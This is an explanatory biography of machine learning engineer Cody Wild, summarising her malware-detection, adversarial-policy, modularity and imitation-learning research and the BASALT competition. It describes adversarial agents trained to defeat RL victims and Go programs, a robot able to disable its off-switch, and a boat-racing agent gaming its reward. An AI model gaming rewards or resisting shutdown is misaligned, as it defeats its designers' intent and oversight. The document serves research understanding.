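# Cody Wild: from data science and machine learning writing to CHAI and Google

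## Education, data science jobs and early writing

Cody Wild is a machine learning engineer who has worked at Google since 2021. After degrees in statistical economics and analytics, she was a data scientist at the online consumer lender LendUp and then at the computer security company Sophos, where she co-wrote papers that came out in April 2018 and March 2019. From 2018 to 2021 she was a research engineer at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

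The computer scientist Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose members study how to build AI systems that serve people's interests, including when nobody can state those interests exactly. CHAI's *Our People* includes an example from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former doctoral student there. In 2017 he and his advisors analysed a game in which a person may want to switch off a robot that can disable its own switch. They showed that the robot is more likely to let the person turn it off if it is uncertain how much the possible outcomes are worth. Research engineers build and run the software and experiments for this kind of work, and often co-author the papers.

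Most of Wild's papers involve neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by connection strengths called weights, adds them up, and sends a result to the layer above. During training, a program feeds in examples, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

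The examples at Sophos were files labeled as malicious or harmless. Reinforcement learning, which Wild took up at CHAI, has no such labels. An agent, such as a simulated robot, tries out actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

### From Tulane to Sophos

Wild holds a B.S. in Statistical Economics from Tulane University and an M.S. in Analytics from the University of San Francisco. Her entry on CHAI's staff page has no dates for either degree. After her master's degree, she worked as an industry data scientist, first at LendUp and then on an applied research team at Sophos Labs, which developed deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) to detect viruses and other malicious files.

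Older antivirus products compare each file with hand-written patterns, called signatures, so they mostly catch malware that somebody has already analysed. A trained model can flag a file that nobody has seen before, but it also raises some false alarms. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags by mistake. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because anyone can raise the detection rate by accepting more false positives. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% is high for a firewall, which would block a thousand out of every million harmless pages.

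### Finding malicious web pages

Wild was the third of four authors on *A Deep Learning Approach to Fast, Format-Agnostic Detection of Malicious Web Content* (Saxe, Harang and colleagues, 2018), which presents a detector designed to be fast enough for firewalls and ordinary computers. Attackers often slip a few lines of malicious code into an otherwise harmless page, for instance through an advertising network or a comment feed, so the detector has to find small pieces of code in documents of very different lengths. Some earlier tools parsed the page's code or ran its scripts in an emulator. The team avoided both methods because they take computing time and because a complicated parser gives attackers another program to exploit.

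Their method first splits the raw text of the page into tokens, roughly words, using one short search pattern. It then divides the sequence of tokens into 16 equal stretches and turns each into a list of 1,024 counts, using a hash function (a formula that maps any string to a number) to assign each token to a slot in the list. Finally, it averages neighbouring lists in pairs to produce 8 lists that each cover an eighth of the page, then 4, then 2, then one for the whole page, which makes 31 lists in all.

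A small neural network, the "inspector", processes all 31 lists with the same weights and produces 1,024 numbers for each. The program then keeps only the largest of the 31 values at each of the 1,024 positions. A snippet that produces a strong response in one sixteenth of the page therefore still counts, however much harmless text surrounds it. A second network turns these 1,024 numbers into a score for whether the page is malicious or benign, plus 25 scores for tags such as "phishing".

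The data came from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through 60 scanners from dozens of security vendors. The team used web pages from the first ten months of 2017. They labelled pages with no detections as benign and pages with three or more as malicious, and discarded pages with one or two. They trained the network on pages that first appeared before a cut-off date and tested it on pages from the following two months, using the vendors' latest verdicts as the correct labels. By the time of those verdicts, the vendors had had time to catch up with new threats, but the network had trained only on pages from before the cut-off.

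At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the network detected 97.2% of malicious pages (the abstract gives 97.5%), and it could process more than 100 pages a second on ordinary hardware. A plain neural network that used a single list of counts for the whole page detected 95.2%, even though it had about 20 million weights and the new design had 4 million. A model built from decision trees reached 95.4% on the same input. When the team removed the larger stretches of the page and kept only the 16 small ones, detection fell by almost four percentage points to 93.4%, and a version with separate weights for each of the 16 did no better.

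The network detected 99.9% of code injection attacks but only 89.5% of phishing pages. Phishing pages made up 0.5% of the malicious samples, so scarce training data may partly explain the lower rate.

Saxe and colleagues also inspected the 20 highest-scoring pages that every vendor had passed as clean, to see whether the network could find threats the vendors had missed. They judged 13 malicious or unwanted. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Three of the 13 were web-filter warning pages, harmless in themselves, and two were Viagra spam. The paper's itemised list also adds up to 11, not 13.

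### ALOHA: training on several labels at once

The 25 tags were a side feature of the web detector. In *ALOHA* (Auxiliary Loss Optimization for Hypothesis Augmentation), Rudd, Ducau and colleagues (2019) examined how much such extra labels contribute, this time for Windows program files. They started from the fact that the usual label discards information. They counted a file as benign if at most one vendor flagged it and as malicious if five or more did, so a file with five detections got the same label as a file with forty.

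The team kept that label as the main target and added three others for training: the number of vendors that flagged the file, the separate verdicts of nine vendors, and 11 descriptive tags, such as ransomware or worm, derived from vendors' names for malware. All the outputs share five layers, which reduce a file to 512 numbers that must contain useful information for every prediction. A finished product needs only the malicious-or-benign score, so its makers can remove the other outputs before release.

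Each output has its own loss. If the network gives a probability p that a file is malicious, the main loss is −log p for a malicious file and −log(1 − p) for a benign one, which makes a confident mistake expensive. For the vendor count, where the network predicts an average of μ detections and the true number is y, the loss is μ − y log μ plus a constant, and it is smallest when μ equals y. Training minimises the weighted total:

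L = L(main) + 0.1 × [L(count) + L(vendors) + L(tags)]

The factor of 0.1 keeps the main task dominant. If a vendor gave no verdict on a file, the missing label has a weight of zero.

The training set held 8.8 million files that first appeared between September 6, 2017 and September 6, 2018, and the test set 7.4 million from October 6 to December 6, 2018. The month in between imitates a product that its makers update monthly, at its most out of date. Rudd and colleagues trained each version five times. These are the average detection rates at four false positive rates:

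| Extra targets in training | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 96.5% |
| Vendor count | 64.5% | 78.5% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| Nine vendors' verdicts | 69.7% | 79.2% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| Eleven tags | 67.7% | 79.2% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.5% | 80.6% | 92.2% | 97.2% |

The combined network improved most on the ordinary one when false alarms were kept very rare. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, the ordinary network missed 57.3% of the malware and the combined network missed 26.5%. At one per hundred, the two performed almost equally well.

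The team tested whether extra targets help simply by restricting the weights a network can settle on, regardless of what the targets contain. They added targets with no new information: a random but fixed label for each file, a copy of the main label, and the main label rewritten as −10 and 10. None significantly improved detection, and the rewritten label seems to have harmed it. This is good evidence that extra targets help because of the information they contain.

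It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from detecting malware better rather than imitating the vendors better, since the vendors' reports supply both the extra targets and the right answers. This concern applies least to the tags, because a single vendor's name for a file is enough to produce one, so tags do not simply repeat the five-vendor rule. On their own, they still raised detection from 42.7% to 67.7% in the strictest test.

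Neither Sophos paper describes what each author did. *ALOHA* lists Rudd, Ducau and Richard Harang as equal contributors, but not Wild.

### When Wild joined CHAI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists Wild as a research engineer from 2018 to 2021. The affiliations on her papers help narrow down when she started. She had a Sophos email address in April 2018, and *ALOHA* still lists her under Sophos in March 2019. By May 2019 she had a Berkeley address, on a paper about agents that make their opponents fail.

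The March 2019 affiliation does not necessarily contradict CHAI's date. Researchers usually credit the employer for whom they did the work, and papers often come out months after an author has left. The last experiments for *ALOHA* must have run after December 6, 2018, when the test data end, but a co-author could have finished her part before then. The evidence fits a start in late 2018, or in early 2019 if CHAI's entry is slightly off. The year 2018 is better supported, but the month is uncertain.

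### Summaries of other people's papers

Wild has also studied machine learning by writing about it. CHAI's entry mentions her habit of "reading and synthesizing technical content from the field", with results online "in both long and short form". On ShortScience.org, where readers post summaries of research papers, the *Latest Summaries* feed has 25 pieces under the name CodyWild from November 2 to December 1, 2020, close to one a day, and another 15 from November 2021. They date from after the Sophos years and cover topics from protein folding to the board game Diplomacy. The only evidence that this is the same Cody Wild is the name and the fit with CHAI's description.

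Wild's summary of *NeRF*, from November 3, 2021, is a good example of her writing. A NeRF, or neural radiance field, is a neural network that stores one three-dimensional scene. Wild explains it by starting with a simpler case she had summarised the day before, a network that stores a flat picture. That network takes the two coordinates of a point and returns the colour there. For a scene, the network takes three coordinates and two angles for the viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density, which is how opaque the scene is at that point.

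Then Wild asks why anyone would want this. One answer is that the network can produce views from angles that were not in the original photographs. The other is size: about 5 megabytes, against 15 gigabytes for a full 3D model. Here she offers a comparison with a curve. To store a cubic polynomial between 0 and 10,000, nobody would save thousands of points along it; it is enough to save the coefficients and compute any point on demand. (Wild counts three coefficients where a general cubic has four, which does the comparison no harm.)

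Wild then explains training. The program takes a photograph with a known viewing direction and follows a ray from the camera into the scene. It adds up the colours that the network predicts along the ray, with opaque points blocking whatever lies behind them. Training reduces the difference between this total and the real colour in the photograph. Wild closes with the main drawback, which is that every new scene needs its own network and one to two days of training on a graphics processor.

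Wild is frank about gaps in her understanding. In the *NeRF* piece, she wonders in passing whether the ray is a line or "possibly" a tube. She opens her summary of *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* by admitting she is "really confused by the central methodology", then lists the parts that do make sense to her.

Wild's summaries could also be sharply critical. In November 2020 she summarised *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, which examines a way to train image networks without human labels. The network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture, such as two crops, but in a busy photograph the crops may show different objects. The researchers suspected that the method had done well because the standard training pictures mostly centre on a single object. They proposed learning from video instead, using a ready-made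 detector to follow each object from frame to frame. Wild thought the explanation was valuable but the proposed solution less so. She objected that such methods are meant for cases where labels are too expensive to collect, and an object detector is itself trained on labelled data.

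## Work at CHAI with Adam Gleave, Daniel Filan and Stuart Russell

In two projects at CHAI, Wild worked with Adam Gleave on how trained neural networks fail and with Daniel Filan on how they are organised inside. Gleave and Filan were both doctoral students of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers from both projects. Russell also co-wrote Wild's papers on imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations instead of from a reward.

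### Adversarial policies

An image classifier that correctly labels a picture of a panda may label it a gibbon after tiny changes to the pixels. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. By 2017 they had shown that similar changes also fool agents trained by reinforcement learning, but these attacks assume that an attacker can edit the agent's observations. A pedestrian can move around in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit its camera image.

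Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether such movement is enough to make an agent fail in *Adversarial Policies*. Wild was the third of six authors on the paper, which came out in May 2019 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020. The team trained adversarial policies, each solely to beat one particular opponent, the "victim", through its actions in a shared environment.

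When two agents learn at the same time, each one's best move depends on what the other does, and both keep changing. The team avoided this problem by freezing the victim's policy. If the victim steps left 70% of the time in some position and never learns, those odds are a fixed part of the adversary's environment, like gravity.

In the two-player game, the chance of reaching each next state depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action v. Call this T(s, a, v). A frozen victim chooses v with fixed probabilities π(v | s), so the adversary can treat the game as one with the rule

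T′(s, a) = Σ π(v | s) × T(s, a, v), summed over the victim's possible actions v.

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so only the attacker still has choices to make, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train it. The attacker does not need access to the victim's weights, but it does need to play against the victim many times. Assuming a frozen victim is fairly realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop changing it.

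The victims were simulated robots that a team at OpenAI had trained by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of each game. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

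In their slides on the paper, Gleave and colleagues give these win rates for the victims' opponents:

| Game | Victim's task | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a blocker to the finish line | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Score a penalty against a goalkeeper | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the other wrestler falls | 71% | 63% |

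In the first two games, the adversary never stands up. It lies on the ground with its limbs contorted, and the victim stumbles or fails to kick the ball. In sumo, an adversary that falls over loses immediately, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

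Strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the victims. The team tested this with an opponent that moved at random and another that stayed limp. These won 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, where the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, but under 1% in the other games.

In the most informative experiment, the team blindfolded the victim by replacing only its information about its opponent's position with a constant value. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate against the blindfolded runner fell from 86% to 1%, while the normal blocker's rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary must therefore win by affecting what the runner sees, since it does almost nothing to block it.

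These results also form a cycle. The blindfolded runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner. This is a problem for self-play because proofs that it converges usually assume there are no such cycles. Where there are, an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting better in general.

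The team also recorded the victim network's activations, the numbers its units produce during a game. They fitted a statistical model to activations from games against a normal opponent and found that the adversary caused the least likely ones. Unusual activations do not fully explain the victim's failures, because an opponent that moved at random caused activations that were only slightly more likely, yet it almost never won in You Shall Not Pass.

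Finally, Gleave and colleagues tried to protect the runner by fine-tuning it, or training it further, against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 86% to about 10%. However, a runner fine-tuned only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. A runner fine-tuned against both kept more of its skill, although the normal blocker now won 57% of games.

The team then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and a new adversary won 88% of games. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had not needed to touch it. The retraining seems to have removed the original weakness without making the runner safe. The team thought that training against a growing and varied pool of opponents might work better.

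### Objections and later results

Gleave discussed the paper in 2020 on a podcast hosted by Filan. His main conclusion was that developers should run automated searches for failures alongside ordinary tests. He said the OpenAI team had evaluated its robots well by the standards of the field, and the robots kept their balance even under random pushes, but they still had failures that nobody would have thought to look for. He also said that the paper was not only about security, because an agent could run into such failures by chance, without an attacker.

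Gleave could only guess why the attack works. A kicker might learn to adjust its step to the goalkeeper's posture. If a goalkeeper twists its limbs far outside the usual range, the adjustment could become so large that the kicker loses its balance.

Filan questioned whether the attack differs from editing the input, since the victim's input is just a list of joint positions, and the adversary controls some of them. Gleave replied that the adversary cannot choose those numbers freely, because its limbs cannot pass through each other, its joints have limits, and a goalkeeper that leaves its area loses. The weaker results in sumo suggest that such constraints make the attack harder.

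The team had also proposed that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. The adversary won much less often in sumo between four-legged "ant" robots, where its joint positions make up 15 numbers instead of the 24 for humanoids. Gleave conceded that this comparison is flawed because four-legged robots are also harder to knock over. Filan suggested matching an ant adversary against a humanoid victim, which would help separate the two explanations.

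Gleave said that he, like the victims, would be vulnerable if somebody could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, because they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. An agent that learned from its defeats might avoid this, but reinforcement learning is slow, and a robot could lose many games before it adapted.

He also acknowledged that the victims were far from the best AI systems of the time. He expected game programs such as AlphaGo, which look several moves ahead, to be much harder to beat, because the adversary would have to fool the network even after the program had examined the consequences of a bad move.

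Look-ahead was weaker protection than this suggests. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at settings where it plays better than any human. Amateurs could beat the adversaries. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained adversaries defeated all of them. As with the retrained runner, a defence can stop a known attack and leave room for a new one. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced another attack, which uses large language models.

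### Measuring how a network divides into groups

Wild worked with Filan on understanding the internal structure of neural networks. If a network consists of parts that do separate jobs, people can study it one part at a time. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such parts, so the team looked for signs that they appear anyway.

Wild, Filan, Shlomi Hod, Andrew Critch and Russell began with small image classifiers in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They treated each network as a graph, with units as points and weights as the strengths of the lines between them, ignoring the sign of each weight. A network is clusterable if its units divide into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups.

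They measured this with the normalized cut, or n-cut. For groups X₁ to Xₖ, the formula is

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the connections from group Xᵢ to units outside it. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection weights of each unit in the group, so a connection between two members counts twice. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

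In a network of four units, suppose A and B are joined by a connection of weight 4, C and D by another of weight 4, and B and C by one of weight 1. The connection weights at A, B, C and D add up to 4, 5, 5 and 4. If A and B form one group and C and D the other, each group has a volume of 9 and only the connection between B and C crosses between groups. The n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If the groups are instead A with C and B with D, every connection crosses, and the n-cut is 9/9 + 9/9 = 2, the highest possible value for two groups.

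A real network has too many possible groupings to try them all, so the team used spectral clustering. This method uses the graph's connections to give each unit a position in space, so that strongly connected units tend to lie close together. It then groups units that are near each other. The resulting grouping is good, but not necessarily the best one.

Their networks had four hidden layers of 256 units. After ordinary training, the team pruned each network, gradually removing 90% of its weights while training continued. They divided each pruned network into four groups and calculated the n-cut. Then they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and recalculated the n-cut for each shuffle. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys any pattern in their arrangement.

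The team trained ten networks for each row of the table below. The three datasets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Dropout switches off random units at each training step to stop the network from relying too heavily on any of them.

| Dataset | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
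|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of the networks were more clusterable than chance would explain, but the effect was modest. Dividing the n-cut by four gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group. Even in the best row, that share is 43%, compared with about 60% in a network before training. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were a clear exception, as half of them were less clusterable than all of the shuffled versions of themselves.

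The team thought dropout might blur the groups by spreading each unit's connections more widely. To their surprise, it consistently made the groups more distinct, and they had no explanation for this.

Pruning also lowered the n-cut, partly because it leaves fewer connections. To test the effect of learning, the team trained networks on random images with random labels. With too many images to memorise, pruned networks were generally no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the team used few enough images to memorise and no dropout, all ten networks were more clusterable than every shuffled version. Some learning, even if only memorisation, therefore seems necessary for this difference.

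CHAI (2021) announced the follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, with Stephen Casper as an additional author. The paper extended the method to convolutional networks, which are designed for images, including large ones trained on ImageNet photographs. Many of these were also more clusterable than random networks with the same weights. The team could strengthen the effect by rewarding clusterability during training, and in simple networks this reduced accuracy only slightly.

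### What the groups do

Well-separated groups are useful for understanding a network only if they do different things. In the 2020 paper, the team tested this by disabling a group's units within one layer and measuring how much accuracy fell. They counted a group as important if it held at least 5% of the layer's units, if disabling it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if that drop was larger than the drop from disabling any of 100 random sets of the same size. Some groups met all three conditions, but many did not. The team warned that the paper "provides almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

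Hod, Casper and colleagues, again including Wild, looked further into this question in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They compared each group with 19 random sets of units from the same layer. They disabled groups and also generated images designed to excite all of a group's units at once. If one image can excite the whole group strongly, its units probably respond to related features.

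In one demonstration, each picture showed two narrow digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Almost all the groups in its first layer responded mainly to one half of the picture. The team was looking for this kind of division of labour, although the task was designed to encourage it.

On ordinary image tasks, Hod and colleagues found more highly important groups than chance would produce, but the average group was often not especially important. On a scale where 1 means as important as a random set, the average was 1.21 for one large ImageNet network and 0.68 for a smaller one trained on CIFAR-10. The groups tended to respond to shared features of the input but showed little sign of specialising in particular classes, such as cats or trucks. The method cannot identify what a group does, so it is best suited to picking out groups for closer study.

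*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 ICLR workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues, combined the two lines of work. They concluded that image networks are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The evidence for specialisation is weaker than that wording suggests, because the average group was ordinary.

More recent work also suggests that separating the groups is not enough to give them distinct functions. In 2025, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues trained networks to form groups that interact as little as possible, but the groups became no more specialised in particular tasks. The networks did form smaller circuits, so each computation involved fewer parts, which could make the networks easier to study.

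### Wild's part in the research

There is little evidence of what Wild did on either project. *Adversarial Policies* has no statement of individual contributions. In the 2020 interview, Gleave credited Michael Dennis for persisting with the training method when Gleave expected it to fail. He also said that "someone else" had run the experiments on activations, but did not name that person, who could have been Wild or another co-author.

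Filan (2024) thanks Wild as one of four collaborators on the two chapters on clusterability in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation based partly on these papers. Filan wrote that the dissertation would "at least have been very difficult to produce" without its collaborators, but did not describe what each of them did. The 2021 paper by Hod and colleagues lists Hod, Casper and Filan as equal contributors, which suggests that they did most of the work on it.

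## Work with Rohin Shah: the Alignment Newsletter, imitation learning and Minecraft

Wild also worked with Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at CHAI who studied how AI systems can learn what people want. She summarised papers for his Alignment Newsletter and worked with him on a study of imitation learning and on a competition in the video game Minecraft. Steven Wang, another research engineer at CHAI, co-wrote the papers from both projects.

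### The Alignment Newsletter

In April 2018 Shah started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It grew out of emails to his colleagues at CHAI. Contributors summarised papers and usually added signed opinions, because Shah thought researchers tend to present their own work too favourably. After a year the newsletter had 889 subscribers, far more than the number of researchers in the field.

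Shah announced Wild as a contributor in issue 53, in spring 2019. By September the newsletter had eight active summarisers, all of whom could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). It had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, and reached issue 173 that July.

Wild wrote 14 summaries for issues 53, 57, 58, 60 and 65, and added an opinion to all but one. Her first covered a paper by Chunyuan Li and colleagues on intrinsic dimension, a measure of how much freedom a network needs in training. A network with a million weights can normally change in a million independent directions. Li and colleagues restricted training to a smaller number of random directions, and defined the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number that gives 90% of normal performance. Wild found the paper interesting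 but was unsure about the threshold, because people may care about the last 10% and it may be the hardest part to reach.

In issue 57, she covered experiments on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could learn just as well on its own from the same starting weights. Hattie Zhou and colleagues varied the procedure for finding these small networks and found, for example, that a weight's starting sign seems to matter more than its exact size. Wild would have liked a theory that tied the results together, but she respected the team for "designing and running clean, clear experiments" without inventing explanations for the sake of it.

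Several of her opinions concern imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator would do in each situation. If the policy makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make another. Wild praised a method by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues that pulls the agent back towards familiar situations, saying she thought behavioural cloning was "too brittle of a conceptual frame" for really robust agents.

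She also worried that an imitator may never outperform its demonstrator. Liyiming Ke and colleagues had argued that an agent should commit to one of an expert's ways of acting instead of trying to cover them all. If a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, an agent that averages the two will hit it. Wild suspected that committing to one way would make it even harder to beat the expert, though she saw that difficulty as a problem with imitation learning in general.

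Daniel Brown and colleagues proposed a possible way around it. They cloned a demonstrator, added more and more random noise to the clone's actions, and assumed that the noisier versions were worse. A program can learn a reward from that ranking and use it to train a better agent. Wild called this a clever trick but wanted more justification for the assumption.

Wild did not say in any of her 13 opinions how dangerous AI might become, or when. Shah discussed both questions in his own opinions in the same issues. In issue 58 he wrote that his main worry about existential risk was an AI system that acquires the wrong goal during training, and in issue 60 he put significant probability on advanced AI arriving soon. Wild discussed safety only where a paper did, as in her summary of the paper by Ke and colleagues. She may well have had views on AI risk, but she had little reason to state them because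 she was mostly summarising ordinary machine learning papers.

These opinions are gentler than some of her summaries on ShortScience.org, perhaps partly because Shah had decided at the newsletter's outset to avoid strong criticism of individual papers.

### Representation learning for imitation

There is better evidence of Wild's role in this project than in the earlier ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) lists Xin Chen, Sam Toyer and Wild as equal contributors. A short biography in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) credits Wild with "implementation, tooling, and experiment design" for research on representation learning for imitation and on attacks against reinforcement learning policies. The latter fits the adversarial policies project.

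The team wanted to know whether an agent needs fewer demonstrations if it also learns to extract useful features from images. Most of their experiments used behavioural cloning, which adjusts the policy π to maximise the average of log π(a | x) over pairs of an image x and the demonstrator's action a. If the demonstrator turned left, the pair contributes −0.22 when the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.8, and −2.30 when it gives "left" a probability of 0.1.

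Representation learning trains part of the same network, the encoder, on a separate exercise. The encoder turns an image into a list of 128 numbers, and the exercise requires those numbers to contain information about some target, such as the next image. Chen and colleagues broke existing methods down into a few design choices:

- what the encoder receives and what the target is
- which loss function to use
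- whether to alter the images at random
- which extra layers to attach for the exercise and discard afterwards
- whether to finish the exercise before imitation begins (pretraining) or do both at once (joint training)

They released software that lets researchers change each choice separately, and used it to build five methods:

| Method | Exercise |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | Match two altered copies of the same frame |
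| Temporal CPC | Match two frames that are eight steps apart |
| VAE | Compress a frame and reconstruct it |
| Dynamics | Predict the next frame from the current frame and action |
| Inverse dynamics | Work out which action led from one frame to the next |

SimCLR and temporal CPC are contrastive methods, which train the encoder to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A common formula for this is InfoNCE. In a batch of K pairs, let f(xᵢ, yⱼ) be the network's score for how well image xᵢ matches target yⱼ. Training increases the average of

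log [ exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) × Σ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ], with the sum running over all K targets.

With four pairs, a network that scores every match equally gets log 1, or 0. If it gives the right match a score of 2 and the three wrong ones 0, it gets about 1.05. The upper limit is log 4, or about 1.39.

The ten tasks came from three benchmarks. Three tasks used simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 250 demonstrations each from a trained agent. Four were simple video games from Procgen, where the team trained on 100 levels and tested on 100 others. The last three came from MAGICAL, which tests whether an imitator can cope with changes to its surroundings. For these, the team used only five human demonstrations per task, but also trained the encoder on 150,000 steps of random behaviour.

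The team also needed a strong baseline for a fair test. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had shown that altering the training images can help as much as sophisticated representation learning, so they compared their methods with behavioural cloning on images randomly shifted, rotated, blurred and recoloured by small amounts. The pretrained versions also used altered images during cloning. These are average scores for some of the tasks, over at least five training runs each.

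| Task | Cloning alone | With altered images | Plus SimCLR pretraining | Plus VAE pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 617 | 690 | 687 | 458 |
| Finger-spin | 940 | 730 | 726 | 751 |
| Reacher-easy | 452 | 874 | 907 | 880 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| Miner, new levels | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| MatchRegions | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

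Altering the images usually made far more difference than pretraining. In a few tasks the alterations made performance worse, most clearly in finger-spin, where the right action depends on the angle of a simulated finger. Rotating the image changes that angle but not the action the network is supposed to copy.

The case for pretraining is even weaker than it looks from the number of significant results. The full results compare a pretrained network with the baseline 70 times, and nine of those comparisons show a statistically significant improvement. The team did not correct for the number of tests, so three or four would be expected by chance. Seven of the nine are in finger-spin and MoveToRegion, where altered images had lowered the baseline and cloning alone did about as well as the pretrained networks or better.

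Joint training worked better in the DeepMind tasks, where the average score beat the baseline in 14 of 15 comparisons. In MAGICAL it could lower scores drastically. With temporal CPC, the score on MoveToCorner fell from 0.80 to 0.02. If the team had used only the DeepMind tasks, they might have concluded that representation learning generally helps imitation.

Chen and colleagues suggested that the methods pick up the wrong details. In ordinary photographs, large visual differences often match the labels, as with a plane against the sky and a deer in a forest. For an agent, a turn of a few degrees can change the correct action from left to right while the image hardly changes. In the game CoinRun, SimCLR responded mostly to the background, whose shape makes frames easy to tell apart, and less to obstacles and gold.

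Such features might still help a network predict reward. When the team plotted the VAE's representations of CoinRun frames from seven demonstrations, frames with similar expected rewards grouped together, but frames with the same action did not. This was only a visual check. The team also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's, and trains the agent to make that network mistake one for the other. The second network is similar to a reward function, but pretraining rarely helped GAIL either.

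In the paper's limitations section, the team writes that they only investigated behavioural cloning, although they also tested GAIL. The study's scope was still limited, because they did not test methods that directly learn a reward or the long-term value of each action.

### The BASALT competition

The other project dealt with the broader problem of how to train an agent when nobody can write down a suitable reward. In July 2021, Shah, Wild, Wang and ten others proposed the MineRL Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, or BASALT, as a competition for the NeurIPS conference. Shah was the lead organiser.

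Agents often find ways to collect reward without doing what their designers intended. One trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle forever, picking up bonus points without finishing the race. Shah and colleagues argued that designers should treat a reward as possibly flawed evidence of what they want, rather than as the final definition of good behaviour. People can supply more evidence by demonstrating a task or comparing two attempts at it.

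The proposal gives the example of an assistant whose owner asks it to buy a diamond necklace without realising that this would leave too little money for rent. Nobody can list in advance every order an assistant should question. It could instead learn from people when to ask for confirmation.

The proposal also cites arguments by Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that powerful agents with the wrong objectives could cause an existential catastrophe. Because the proposal has 13 authors, this passage is weak evidence of Wild's own opinion.

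Researchers usually tested such methods in environments designed for reinforcement learning, which can give away the goal. In many Atari games, a player who does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so even an agent driven purely by curiosity tends to score well. Minecraft players explore and build in an open world and choose their own goals. The organisers set four tasks there:

- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
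- build a pen next to a village house and lure two animals into it
- build a house that matches the others in a village, without damaging the village

It would be hard to write a program that judges whether a picture is scenic or a house fits its surroundings, so the organisers provided written descriptions and human demonstrations but no reward. Teams could use any method that did not extract hidden information from the game.

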